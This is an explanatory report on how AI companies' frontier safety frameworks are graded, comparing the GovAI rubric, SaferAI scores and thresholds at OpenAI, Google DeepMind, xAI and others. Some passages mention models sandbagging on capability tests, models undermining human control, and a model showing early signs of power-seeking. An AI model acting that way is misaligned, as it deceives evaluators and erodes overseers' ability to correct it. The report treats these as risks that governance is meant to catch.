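Larkfield could improve its feasibility grade by promising to secure the weights only against criminal groups, not states. It could probably keep that promise, but a foreign intelligence service might steal the model, so credibility would suffer. Titus, by contrast, wanted Anthropic to strengthen its promise. Anthropic had promised that, for its next level of models, advanced attackers such as states would be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense", and Titus thought that theft by any attacker should be unlikely.

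A stricter promise can be worse for the public if the company is less likely to keep it. Suppose a strict framework would prevent 90% of the expected harm if followed, but the company has only a 30% chance of following it. A more modest framework would prevent 50%, with an 80% chance of being followed. If a framework prevents nothing when ignored, the strict one prevents 27% of the harm on average and the modest one 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a grader shouldn't reward tough wording alone. Anthropic's original promise to pause was strict, and the company later withdrew it.

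The opposite mistake is to reward promises that are easy to keep. A company that commits to nothing beyond its current practice will score very well on feasibility. The rubric guards against this only if the grader also lowers the company's credibility grade and readers look at both grades.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that robustness also has drawbacks. With a threshold of 10 points, Larkfield would sometimes hold back a harmless model because of an error in the trial. That would cost it money and give managers a reason to dispute the result, so a wider safety margin could make compliance less likely.

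Within transparency, clarity requires concise wording, while comprehensiveness requires enough detail for someone else to replicate the company's approach. To replicate Larkfield's trial, a researcher would need to know the tasks, the number of participants, the time they had and how the company marked their answers. That could take ten pages and make the commitments hard to find. A short policy with a technical appendix would solve most of the problem, but full details of the tests and filters could help an attacker. Titus cited this risk as a reason to be careful about how much companies publish. A company could give the details to auditors and publish a summary, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

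### Limitations of the rubric

The criteria are broad and mostly require subjective judgment. Two careful people could read Larkfield's policy and disagree about whether its credibility deserves a C or a D, because the rubric doesn't list the provisions that earn each letter. For the same reason, Larkfield can't tell from a D for robustness what to change, so the grader also has to explain the grade.

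Good grading also takes expertise that few people have. Graders need to know enough biology to judge the trial, enough about security to judge the promise about model weights, and enough about corporate governance to judge the board's role. Many of the people who know these subjects best work for the companies or advise them.

The seven criteria may not be exhaustive. They also have no weights, so readers have to decide whether an F for external scrutiny matters more than a D for feasibility. The F probably matters more to someone deciding whether to trust Larkfield's account of itself, while the D is more urgent for Larkfield's own security team.

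### Whether anyone has used it

Nobody appears to have published grades for real frameworks using the GovAI rubric. The paper's sample table grades hypothetical frameworks. In September 2026, Zhu still listed the rubric only as a proposal.

The closest recent exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. The four indicators in that area were risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These are the four dimensions of the SaferAI study, so the index uses different criteria from GovAI's rubric, although both give letter grades.

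The need for inside information may be one reason nobody has used the rubric. A researcher with only public documents can grade transparency with some confidence but would have to guess at much of the rest. An auditor with inside access could do better, but might need the company's permission to publish the grades.

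## Turning judgments into scores

Alaga and colleagues suggest organizing the grading as a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. The choice affects what the graders know, how easily they influence one another and how much the exercise costs.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

In a survey, independent experts from government, academia or civil society give a framework a letter grade from A to F on each of the seven criteria. The questionnaire describes each criterion and lists its indicators, and respondents may add their reasons and main uncertainties. The organizers then report the average grade for each criterion, ideally with the spread. Alaga and colleagues would like more than 20 respondents but expect this will often be impossible, because few people have the expertise and the form takes a long time to fill in. A survey is still the cheapest of the three methods. Its weakness is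 that a fixed questionnaire leaves no room for discussion, so nobody corrects a respondent who misreads a commitment.

A Delphi study adds a workshop to the same survey, where participants discuss the combined grades and reasons before deciding whether to change their own grades. The organizers can repeat this until everyone agrees. Discussion should catch misreadings, but workshops are hard to schedule, which lowers response rates. Participants may also follow the most prominent expert rather than the best argument.

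In an audit, a company commissions academics, a civil society group or an audit firm to grade its framework against the rubric. The auditors can interview key staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. An audit takes the most time and may cost the most, and it works only if the company cooperates. The company also chooses the auditors and will probably have them sign nondisclosure agreements, which gives it some control over what the public learns.

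The Future of Life Institute's index is similar to the survey method but uses seven reviewers instead of 20. The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0, and then averages them. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C came from seven Cs or from three As, a C and three Fs.

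### The SaferAI procedure

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the SaferAI study, one researcher scored every company on risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and a second scored every company on governance. Two other researchers then reviewed the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained.

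The team contrasts this approach with expert panels, which it thinks depend heavily on undocumented judgment calls. The team publishes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a score by pointing to a passage the graders missed, which it couldn't do with a confidential letter grade.

Each score is one of seven percentages:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
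| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject, with almost no detail |
| 25% | It partly addresses the subject, but the details are sparse |
| 50% | It takes a structured approach with adequate information, but important gaps remain |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with only minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and mature, and covers unusual cases |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

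The steps between scores are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to separate silence from a bare mention, or near-perfect from perfect, than to distinguish grades in the middle. But when the scores are averaged, a 50% counts for exactly twice as much as a 25%, although nobody has shown that a "structured approach" with important gaps is worth twice as much as one with sparse details.

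### How Meta got 27%

The study combines its criteria in layers, with a weight at each layer. Here is how the revised version calculates Meta's score for risk analysis and evaluation.

1. **Defining a risk tolerance.** Meta gets 75% for describing its tolerance in words, 10% for attaching probabilities and 0% for putting numbers on both probability and severity. The three count equally, so the average is 28%.
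2. **Setting a risk tolerance.** The definition counts for 80% of this score and the process for choosing the tolerance for 20%. Meta gets 0% for process, so its score is 0.8 × 28, or 22%.
3. **The whole dimension.** Setting a tolerance counts for 35%, and turning it into thresholds for 65%. Meta has 29% for thresholds, so it gets 0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29, or 27%.

The dimension counts for a quarter of the total, so it adds just under seven points to Meta's overall score. If Meta published a complete numerical tolerance and got 100% on all three criteria in the first step, its overall score would rise by about five points.

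Detailed scores also let readers find mistakes. Meta's 29% for thresholds includes 33% for key risk indicators. But its scores on the three criteria in that group are 50%, 0% and 25%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, which gives 25%. With that correction, Meta would get 27% for thresholds and 25% for the dimension. For ten of the twelve companies, the total for this group doesn't match its parts, perhaps because the team changed some scores without updating the totals. The errors change any company's overall score by about half a point at most.

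### When outside verification replaces other scores

The study scores safeguards differently. For security measures and measures against misuse separately, it averages a score for how precisely a company defines them (weighted 60%) and a score for evidence that they are sufficient (40%). A third score, for outside verification, replaces that average if it is higher.

Suppose a company gets 25% for its definitions and 10% for its evidence, for a weighted average of 19%. If its process for having independent experts verify the safeguards gets 75%, the company's score becomes 75% instead. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company can show accountability in different ways and shouldn't lose marks for relying on outsiders who do the job well.

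The rule, however, gives no credit for modest improvements. OpenAI's two main scores are 50% and 25% for both kinds of safeguard, so it gets 40%. Its 25% for outside verification doesn't raise that result. The rule didn't raise any of the twelve companies' scores. It also gives no extra credit to a company that has both well-documented safeguards and good outside checks, although each could catch mistakes in the other.

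### Adding and multiplying

A weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In the SaferAI study, the policy on pausing development counts for about 3% of the total, so a company with no such policy could more than make up the loss elsewhere. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade partly for this reason. They say a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy. Its grades would average 2.9 on the grade-point scale, or roughly a B−.

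They expect readers to average the grades in their heads anyway, so in a footnote they suggest a formula that multiplies the three category scores. Suppose two frameworks have these scores between 0 and 1:

| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.162 |
| Framework B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher product. A resembles the company that tested reliably for help with nerve agents but not for other dangers. B seems the better framework, which fits the aim of Alaga and colleagues, who meant the formula to discourage low scores in any category.

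They also wanted some categories to count more than others, and here the formula fails. It multiplies each score by a weight:

(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance)

This multiplies the plain product by w₁w₂w₃, which is the same number for every framework, so no set of positive weights can change the order. If effectiveness gets a weight of 3 and the others 1, A's result triples to 0.486 and B's to 0.648, leaving B ahead by the same proportion.

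Exponents would work as weights. If the grader squares effectiveness, B's score goes from a third higher than A's to four times as high (0.130 against 0.032). If the grader uses the square root instead, so that effectiveness counts for less, A scores higher (0.362 against 0.279).

Multiplying grades also has problems. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so any two frameworks with a zero tie, however different their other grades are. The ranking can depend on how the grader turns letters into numbers. Suppose one framework gets E, A and A, and another gets three Cs. If A is 5 and F is 0, the products are 25 and 27, so the second framework scores higher. If A is 6 and F is 1, the products are 72 and 64, so the first does. An average would put the first framework ahead on either scale.

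The case for multiplying is also stronger for some categories than for others. It makes sense to multiply effectiveness by adherence, because a good plan protects nobody if the company ignores it. But a good plan that the company follows in secret still protects people even if assurance is zero, so it would probably be better to report assurance separately.

### Whether another grader would agree

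The boundaries between SaferAI's percentages are as vague as those between the middle grades in the GovAI rubric, where a D means "major areas for improvement" and an E means "significant weaknesses". OpenAI and xAI both get 50% for their policies on pausing, though OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical thresholds and xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Stelling and colleagues themselves call xAI's commitment heavily hedged, and another grader could easily have given it 25%.

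They call the disagreement within their team minimal but don't measure it with an agreement statistic. The reviewers also saw the first researcher's scores and reasons before giving their own opinion, which makes agreement more likely. A better test would have been for a second person to score a sample of criteria without seeing the first scores.

The usual measure for such a test is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Zhu's study of revisions shows why the percentage of matching answers isn't enough. On a set of disputed items, new coders matched the existing codes 93% of the time on whether a change was material, but alpha was only 0.43. Nearly all the changes were material, so two coders would have agreed most of the time by chance. Scores on many SaferAI criteria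 are similarly uniform. For instance, eleven of the twelve companies get 0% for using outsiders to look for unknown risks.

The study's revision gives some indirect evidence of how much the scores can change. In the first version, Meta led on risk analysis and evaluation with 30%, and OpenAI had 25%. In the revised version, OpenAI leads with 28%, and Meta has 27%. OpenAI's framework had not changed, so its three extra points came from the grading.

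Random errors matter less in the overall score because many of them cancel out. If all 65 scores counted equally and each was 20 points too high or too low at random, the typical error would be about 2.5 points in a company's total and about 3.5 points in the difference between two companies. A gap of two or three points therefore means very little. The weights can also affect the ranking.

Errors from a consistently strict grader don't cancel out. But the same person scored all twelve companies on a given dimension, so strictness would lower every company's marks and leave their order mostly intact. Comparisons between dimensions are less reliable. A framework combining the best provisions from every company would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies may be better at governance, or the person who scored it may have been more generous than the person who scored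 risk analysis.

SaferAI's help with G42's framework is harder to allow for. G42 comes third overall and gets 90% for its security thresholds, its management risk committee and its external audits. G42 may simply have taken SaferAI's advice, in which case it would score well on SaferAI's criteria whoever applied them. The graders could also have read a familiar document more generously than they realized. Disclosing the conflict and publishing the quotations lets readers check the scores, but it would have been better for someone outside SaferAI to score G42.

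### Which documents to grade

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and model cards. Stelling and colleagues dropped these sources because large companies publish much more than small ones, and because a paper shows what a company did once, not what it has promised to keep doing. They give the example of a 2022 paper that described letting testers try freely to make a model misbehave. If the company's current framework doesn't mention this kind of testing, it is unclear whether the company still does it.

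The Future of Life Institute's reviewers see model cards, research, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire. This gives a fuller picture of what a company does, but only five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, so the reviewers know more about some than about others.

Grading only the framework allows a fairer comparison of commitments, but the grader still has to decide which documents make up the framework. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved the commitments on security audits into its separate compliance document.

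Even the version number may not identify the text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a file's wording but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. Zhu advises graders to state which version they scored and to score again after a revision. They should also keep a copy of the file.

### Language models as graders

Scoring 780 items by hand takes a lot of work, and frameworks change often, so language models are an obvious way to keep grades up to date. No published work from 2026 seems to grade the quality of safety frameworks this way, but two projects come close.

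*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system that grades the documentation published with AI models. Three language models each label a topic as "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent". The system takes the majority label for each topic and combines the results into a weighted total. The labels resemble SaferAI's scale, but with three steps instead of seven. Language models could probably apply this system to frameworks easily, though it would reward length even more than the human graders do.

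Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to classify changes between versions of safety frameworks, not to judge their quality. On the simpler question of whether a change was material, two of the models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu's final codes on a sample of 50 items, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. They agreed less on whether the company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all, with alphas of about 0.6. Choosing between a score of 25% and 50% for a vague commitment seems more like the second task.

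Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In three repeat runs, Claude's answers about announcements matched each other better (0.86) than they matched Zhu's codes at that stage (about 0.7), because the models used the "partly announced" label much more often than Zhu did. Zhu then reviewed the disputed items and changed many codes, mostly towards the models' answers. Without a second human coder, it is hard to tell whether the models caught real mistakes or their answers influenced Zhu. A majority vote among three similar models could also be wrong, because all three might make the same mistake.

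The published SaferAI scores would be a good test of whether a model can grade frameworks as people do. A researcher could give a model the frameworks and the 65 checklists, hide the human scores, and count how often it chose the same step as the human graders. The model might have seen those scores in training, so newly revised frameworks, scored separately by people, would make a better test. The choice of model also matters, since Claude would be grading the policy of its own developer, Anthropic, alongside those of competitors.

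## Grading thresholds and risk tolerances

A capability threshold determines when a company must add safeguards, and a risk tolerance sets how much risk may remain afterwards. Graders have given low marks for both, mostly because companies describe them in words such as "meaningful" and "severe" that people interpret differently. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), there are still no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or which model capabilities would exceed that level.

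### Making "meaningful uplift" specific

A specific threshold names a capability, a test that measures it, a cut-off on that test, a deadline for acting, and the safeguard the company must then apply. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" (additional help) to people trying to make biological weapons. Two graders could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. The table uses invented numbers to show how the company could add the missing details one at a time.

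| What the company adds | New wording | What graders could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model helps people with a biology degree, but no training in virology, to grow and purify a virus | Helps compared with what? |
| Baseline | Compared with the search engines and textbooks available in 2021 | How would anyone find out? |
| Test | In an eight-week trial with a harmless virus, 100 people use the model and 100 use only the 2021 tools; outside scientists mark the results | How big a difference matters? |
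| Cut-off | The success rate with the model is at least 10 percentage points higher | What if the result is uncertain? |
| Rule for doubt | The model crosses the threshold if the top of the 90% confidence interval reaches 10 points | When must the company act? |
| Deadline | The company finishes the trial before release and acts within seven days of the result | What must it do? |
| Safeguard | Only vetted laboratories may use the model until its filters stop 19 out of 20 expert testers | Are these the right numbers? |

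The rule for handling uncertainty is easy to forget. Suppose 12 of the 100 people with the model succeed, and 5 of the 100 without it. The difference is 7 percentage points, which is below the cut-off. But with groups this small, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. A grader using the best estimate would say the model had not crossed the threshold, while one using the top of the interval would say it had.

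With the full wording, two graders who saw the trial results would agree on whether the model had crossed the threshold, but they might still disagree about whether 10 points is a sensible cut-off. The SaferAI study mainly gives credit for a specific threshold, whereas the GovAI rubric's credibility criterion covers whether there are good reasons for choosing it.

A company that releases models every few weeks can't run an eight-week trial each time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this by using quick automated tests first and slower studies, such as laboratory trials, where the company wants more evidence. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for the automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't list them. The final decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an outsider couldn't work it out from the scores alone.

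### Two OpenAI thresholds

OpenAI's most precise threshold is for AI that can improve itself. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a new generation of models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI for giving a number here.

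The speed test has a cut-off and a fixed baseline, but it would trigger late. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would already have made 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI therefore calls this test a "lagging indicator". The superhuman agent criterion, the "leading indicator", might give an earlier warning, but it has no numerical cut-off, so graders would have to argue about what counts as superhuman.

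OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no numbers (it refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems"), but it still affected what the company did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. Weeks later, it placed Astra at the Critical level.

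A vague threshold can therefore lead to action if the company treats doubt as a reason to act. But the same wording would have supported the opposite decision almost as well, and outsiders would have struggled to show that decision was wrong. The threshold's link to a safeguard was also incomplete. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement, still described the update as planned.

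### Scores for tolerances and thresholds

The SaferAI study looks for numbers at each step from a company's risk tolerance to its safeguards. Key risk indicators (KRIs) measure danger and key control indicators (KCIs) measure protection.

| What the study looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| A risk tolerance that combines probability and severity | No company has one; the best score is 10% |
| KRI thresholds with numbers | Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or below |
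| KCI thresholds with numbers, for safeguards against misuse | No company scores above 10% |
| KCI thresholds with numbers, for security against theft | Google DeepMind scores 50%, and only one other company scores above 0% |
| KCI thresholds for assurance processes | OpenAI scores 50%, and eight companies score 0% |
| Reasons to think that each pair of thresholds keeps risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind scores 50%, and six companies score 10% or below |

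Meta scores highest overall on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost no company gets credit for the process it used to choose its tolerance, such as consulting the public, though Google DeepMind gets 10% for drawing on research and industry forums.

Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's figure for harm from misuse as "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". This sets a severity but no probability, so a reader can't tell whether xAI would consider a 5% chance of harm on that scale next year too high. xAI also gives no risk tolerance for loss of control.

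The scoring seems harsh on xAI. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and gets 10% on a numerical criterion for doing so. xAI gives a more exact figure but apparently gets no credit for it, since its 13% is what a company would get with 50% for a tolerance stated in words and zero on both numerical criteria. Correcting this would change the total only slightly, because neither company gives a probability.

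OpenAI's figure also differs from the one in its document for regulators, where more than 50 deaths in a single incident count as catastrophic. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under that document but fall short of "severe harm" under the other. Graders should record which document a figure comes from.

Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal tolerance as a product of probability and severity, but stating the probability and severity separately is more useful than stating only their product. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. Many people would accept the first risk from a useful technology and refuse the second, but if a company published only the product, readers couldn't tell which one it meant.

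The scores for safeguards depend partly on what counts as a number. Google DeepMind's 50% for security is based on its use of security levels from RAND, a research organization. The levels rank protection by the kind of attacker it should stop. They are categories rather than measurements, but outsiders can look them up. For misuse safeguards, Stelling and colleagues wanted something like a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals. OpenAI promises to identify "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but doesn't publish the numbers in its framework. Publishing them would let readers check the standard, and a target rate alone would probably not help an attacker much.

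Thresholds described in words score higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each score 50% for the KRI thresholds they describe in words, because each company sets several levels that trigger different responses. OpenAI scores 75% for the misuse safeguards it describes in words. It separates three claims the company might have to support: that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch them if they did, and that the people with access are trustworthy.

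### Regrading Google DeepMind after a revision

Google DeepMind removed the figure and dates from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the revision shows how such a change can affect a grade. The table compares the threshold in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) with the one in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the newer wording.

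| Part of the threshold | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development | It "has been used" to do so | Lower |
| Test | Early warning evaluations | The same, and possibly evidence of Google's own research speed | Higher |
| Cut-off | Substantial acceleration, for example a doubling | Substantial acceleration | Lower |
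| Baseline | 2020–2024 | "Historical rates" | Lower |
| Timing | An alert should come before a model reaches the threshold | The same | None |
| Safeguard | Security level 3, and a safety case before general release | The same, and a safety case before certain internal uses | Higher |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Requiring one before large-scale internal use is an improvement, because a model could speed up research inside the company without being released.

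The loss of the figure is not very serious, because version 2.0 already had the words "substantially accelerating" and gave the doubling only as an example. Under the old text, Google DeepMind could have argued that an acceleration of 1.8 times was substantial, or that 2.2 times was not. A grader using the SaferAI scale might reasonably lower the score for a numerical threshold from 25% to 10%, but the framework never had a firm number that would have earned 75%.

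The change of baseline may matter more. Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.1 in 2026. The 2026 speed is more than double the 2020–2024 speed but only 40% above the 2025 speed, an increase the company might not consider substantial. Version 3.0 doesn't specify which historical rates to use, so a steady acceleration could continue for years without clearly crossing the threshold.

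Dropping "can" also delays the trigger. Under the newer text, a model must already have accelerated research to cross the threshold, whereas under version 2.0 the ability to do so could be enough.

Version 3.0 replaced a numerical cybersecurity threshold with a qualitative one. The old threshold was met if a model could help reduce the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least tenfold. The new one requires "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is closer in principle to what a risk tolerance should measure, since a cheaper attack isn't always more harmful. But the framework doesn't define "severe", so the new threshold is harder to check. Google DeepMind (2025) described the revised definitions as a way of identifying the threats that need the strictest governance. That could justify a different threshold,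 but it doesn't explain why the new one has no number.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are earlier thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A GovAI staff member's post, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the framework doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The post also calls a new threshold for stealth "notably vague". A model reaches this threshold when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. Google thus at least treats doubt as a reason to act, much as OpenAI did with Astra, but two graders could disagree about what evidence would rule out the danger.

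For misuse risks, version 3.1 replaces RAND's security level 2 with Google's own "Security Level 2+". The new standard uses level 2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. This makes it stronger, but it only "may include" the extra measures, so a grader who gave credit for using an outside scale has less to check them against.

The missing number makes later results harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Under version 2.0, readers would naturally have asked whether progress had doubled since 2020–2024. The current framework gives them no such figure to compare the finding with.

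### Marginal risk clauses

Safeguards can also weaken while a threshold stays the same. Under a marginal risk clause, a company judges its model by how much risk it adds beyond that of competitors' models or existing tools. If a similar model with weak safeguards is already public, the company may decide that its own model needs less protection.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, but its framework doesn't require the company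 to announce that this affected a decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had a similar clause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both measure misuse capabilities against fixed baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A competitor's release therefore doesn't change these thresholds, only the safeguards that follow. Meta's test instead requires that a model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta's model may not cross the threshold once another company's model can do the same thing.

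Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses tie safety standards to industry practice rather than to the level of risk. Suppose three equally capable models have safeguards that stop 95%, 90% and 70% of attempted misuse. If each company only has to match the weakest, the first two can drop to 70%. If a fourth company then releases a model whose safeguards stop 50%, the other three can drop again. Each of the three can truthfully claim that it only matched a competitor and added little risk, but the share of attempts that succeed against the first company's model has risen from 5% to 50%. OpenAI's clause would slow this decline because it requires the company to stay above the weakest competitor, but the level it has to exceed would still fall whenever a weaker competitor appeared.

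Defenders of these clauses argue that a fixed standard penalizes the careful company. If criminals can easily switch to a model that stops only half of their attempts, a company with stricter filters may lose customers while protecting few people. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, writing that a competitor's release could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. Google DeepMind likewise expects its recommended security levels to be of limited use unless the whole field applies them.

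The argument is strongest when switching is easy and the model with weaker safeguards will stay available, as when a developer has published its weights. It is weaker when the competitor runs the model on its own servers, because the competitor could soon fix its filters, leaving the companies that had lowered their safeguards to match as the weak ones. OpenAI's clause includes no promise to restore its safeguards in that case, and adding one would be easy. A grader who accepts the argument could still give a much better mark to a clause with OpenAI's conditions and a promise to restore safeguards than to one that leaves the comparison to internal reviewers.

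### Whether early numbers do more harm than good

Not everyone agrees that graders should reward numerical risk thresholds at this stage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies decide how much risk would be too much, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It argues that risk thresholds are more principled, but that nobody can yet estimate risk reliably enough to depend on them. On this view, a company needs a numerical tolerance but shouldn't decide whether to release a model based on a risk estimate alone.

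Numerical thresholds help outsiders notice when a company changes its framework, though one objection to them is that they go out of date. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. xAI published its final framework the next month without those thresholds. They may have been badly chosen and would have triggered safeguards for a model that posed little danger, or they may have been working as intended. Either way, outsiders could notice the change because the draft gave numbers. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" would not have set a specific level for Grok 4 to exceed.

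Teaching to the test is a more serious problem. A company normally wants its models to score well, but on a test of dangerous capabilities a high score can mean delay and extra cost. A company with a cut-off of 60% and a model that scores 58% has little reason to spend another month looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A model might also underperform on its own if it can tell that it is being tested, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists two potential responses: using a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

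A precise numerical target for safeguards can also mislead if the test is too easy. A company could meet a target of fewer than 1% successful jailbreaks by testing its filters on 1,000 old prompts copied from the internet, even if skilled attackers got through one time in five. A grader should give credit for a number only if the company also describes the test, including who the attackers are and how long they have.

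The charge of false precision applies much more to some numbers than to others. A yearly probability of catastrophe is estimated through many uncertain steps. The speed of AI research relative to 2020–2024 is also hard to measure, but people inside a company can observe much of what they need and publish how they measured it. It therefore seems reasonable to penalize a company more for removing a number like research speed than for never having published one like the probability of catastrophe.

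Frameworks can also combine numerical thresholds with judgment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and the same is true for any company that tests new kinds of model. A framework could let experts declare a threshold crossed before the score reaches the cut-off, but not let them declare it uncrossed afterwards. OpenAI's process is looser. If a model passes the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's safety advisers can ask for more research, which could lead to either conclusion.

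If a cut-off turns out to be wrong, the company can change it and publish both versions with its reasons. Google DeepMind could have raised its threshold from a doubling of research speed to a tripling and explained why. Graders might have objected that the new threshold was too lenient, but they would have known how much it had changed.

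## Grading internal governance and enforceability

A capability threshold only works if someone at the company is willing to say that a model has crossed it, even when that delays a product. Graders therefore also look at who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, who can object, and how firmly the company has promised to act on the decision.

### The three lines model

Most governance criteria come from ordinary corporate practice, especially the three lines model, which most listed companies use. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains how the model divides the work of managing risk. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, who remain responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as a risk officer's team, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit,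 a permanent team that reports to the board and checks whether everyone else's risk management works.

Suppose a company is about to release a model. The head of product thinks the filters are good enough. The risk officer reads the test results and argues otherwise. The internal auditor takes no side on the filters but tells the board that the people who built the model also ran the tests, and that the risk officer had only two days to review the results.

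The board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. According to Schuett, the risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett uses the episode as a warning but admits it is hard to know whether an internal audit team would have changed anything.

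Internal audit can also take reports from worried staff. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer would probably trust a team outside the management chain more than one inside it.

The evidence that these governance measures work comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices.

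AI companies would have to adapt internal audit to how often they release models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would miss about three releases. They suggest auditing different things on different schedules. Checks on a model's dangerous abilities go out of date quickly and need scarce specialists. Checks on governance, such as who can override a decision to hold back a release, are cheaper and stay valid for longer. In 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about whether companies followed their safety frameworks.

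### What the frameworks contain

In 2023, Schuett found no public evidence that the leading AI developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. According to Stelling and colleagues, a 2024 Centre for Long-Term Resilience report by Robinson and Ginns also identified weak risk governance. Stelling and colleagues' own scores suggest that companies have since adopted some of the standard practices, though no company has adopted most of them.

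| What the SaferAI study looked for | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for each risk | Microsoft, 75% | 7 |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | 10 |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 7 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 |
| A risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 9 |
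| Protected ways for staff to report problems | Anthropic and G42, 90% | At least 7 |

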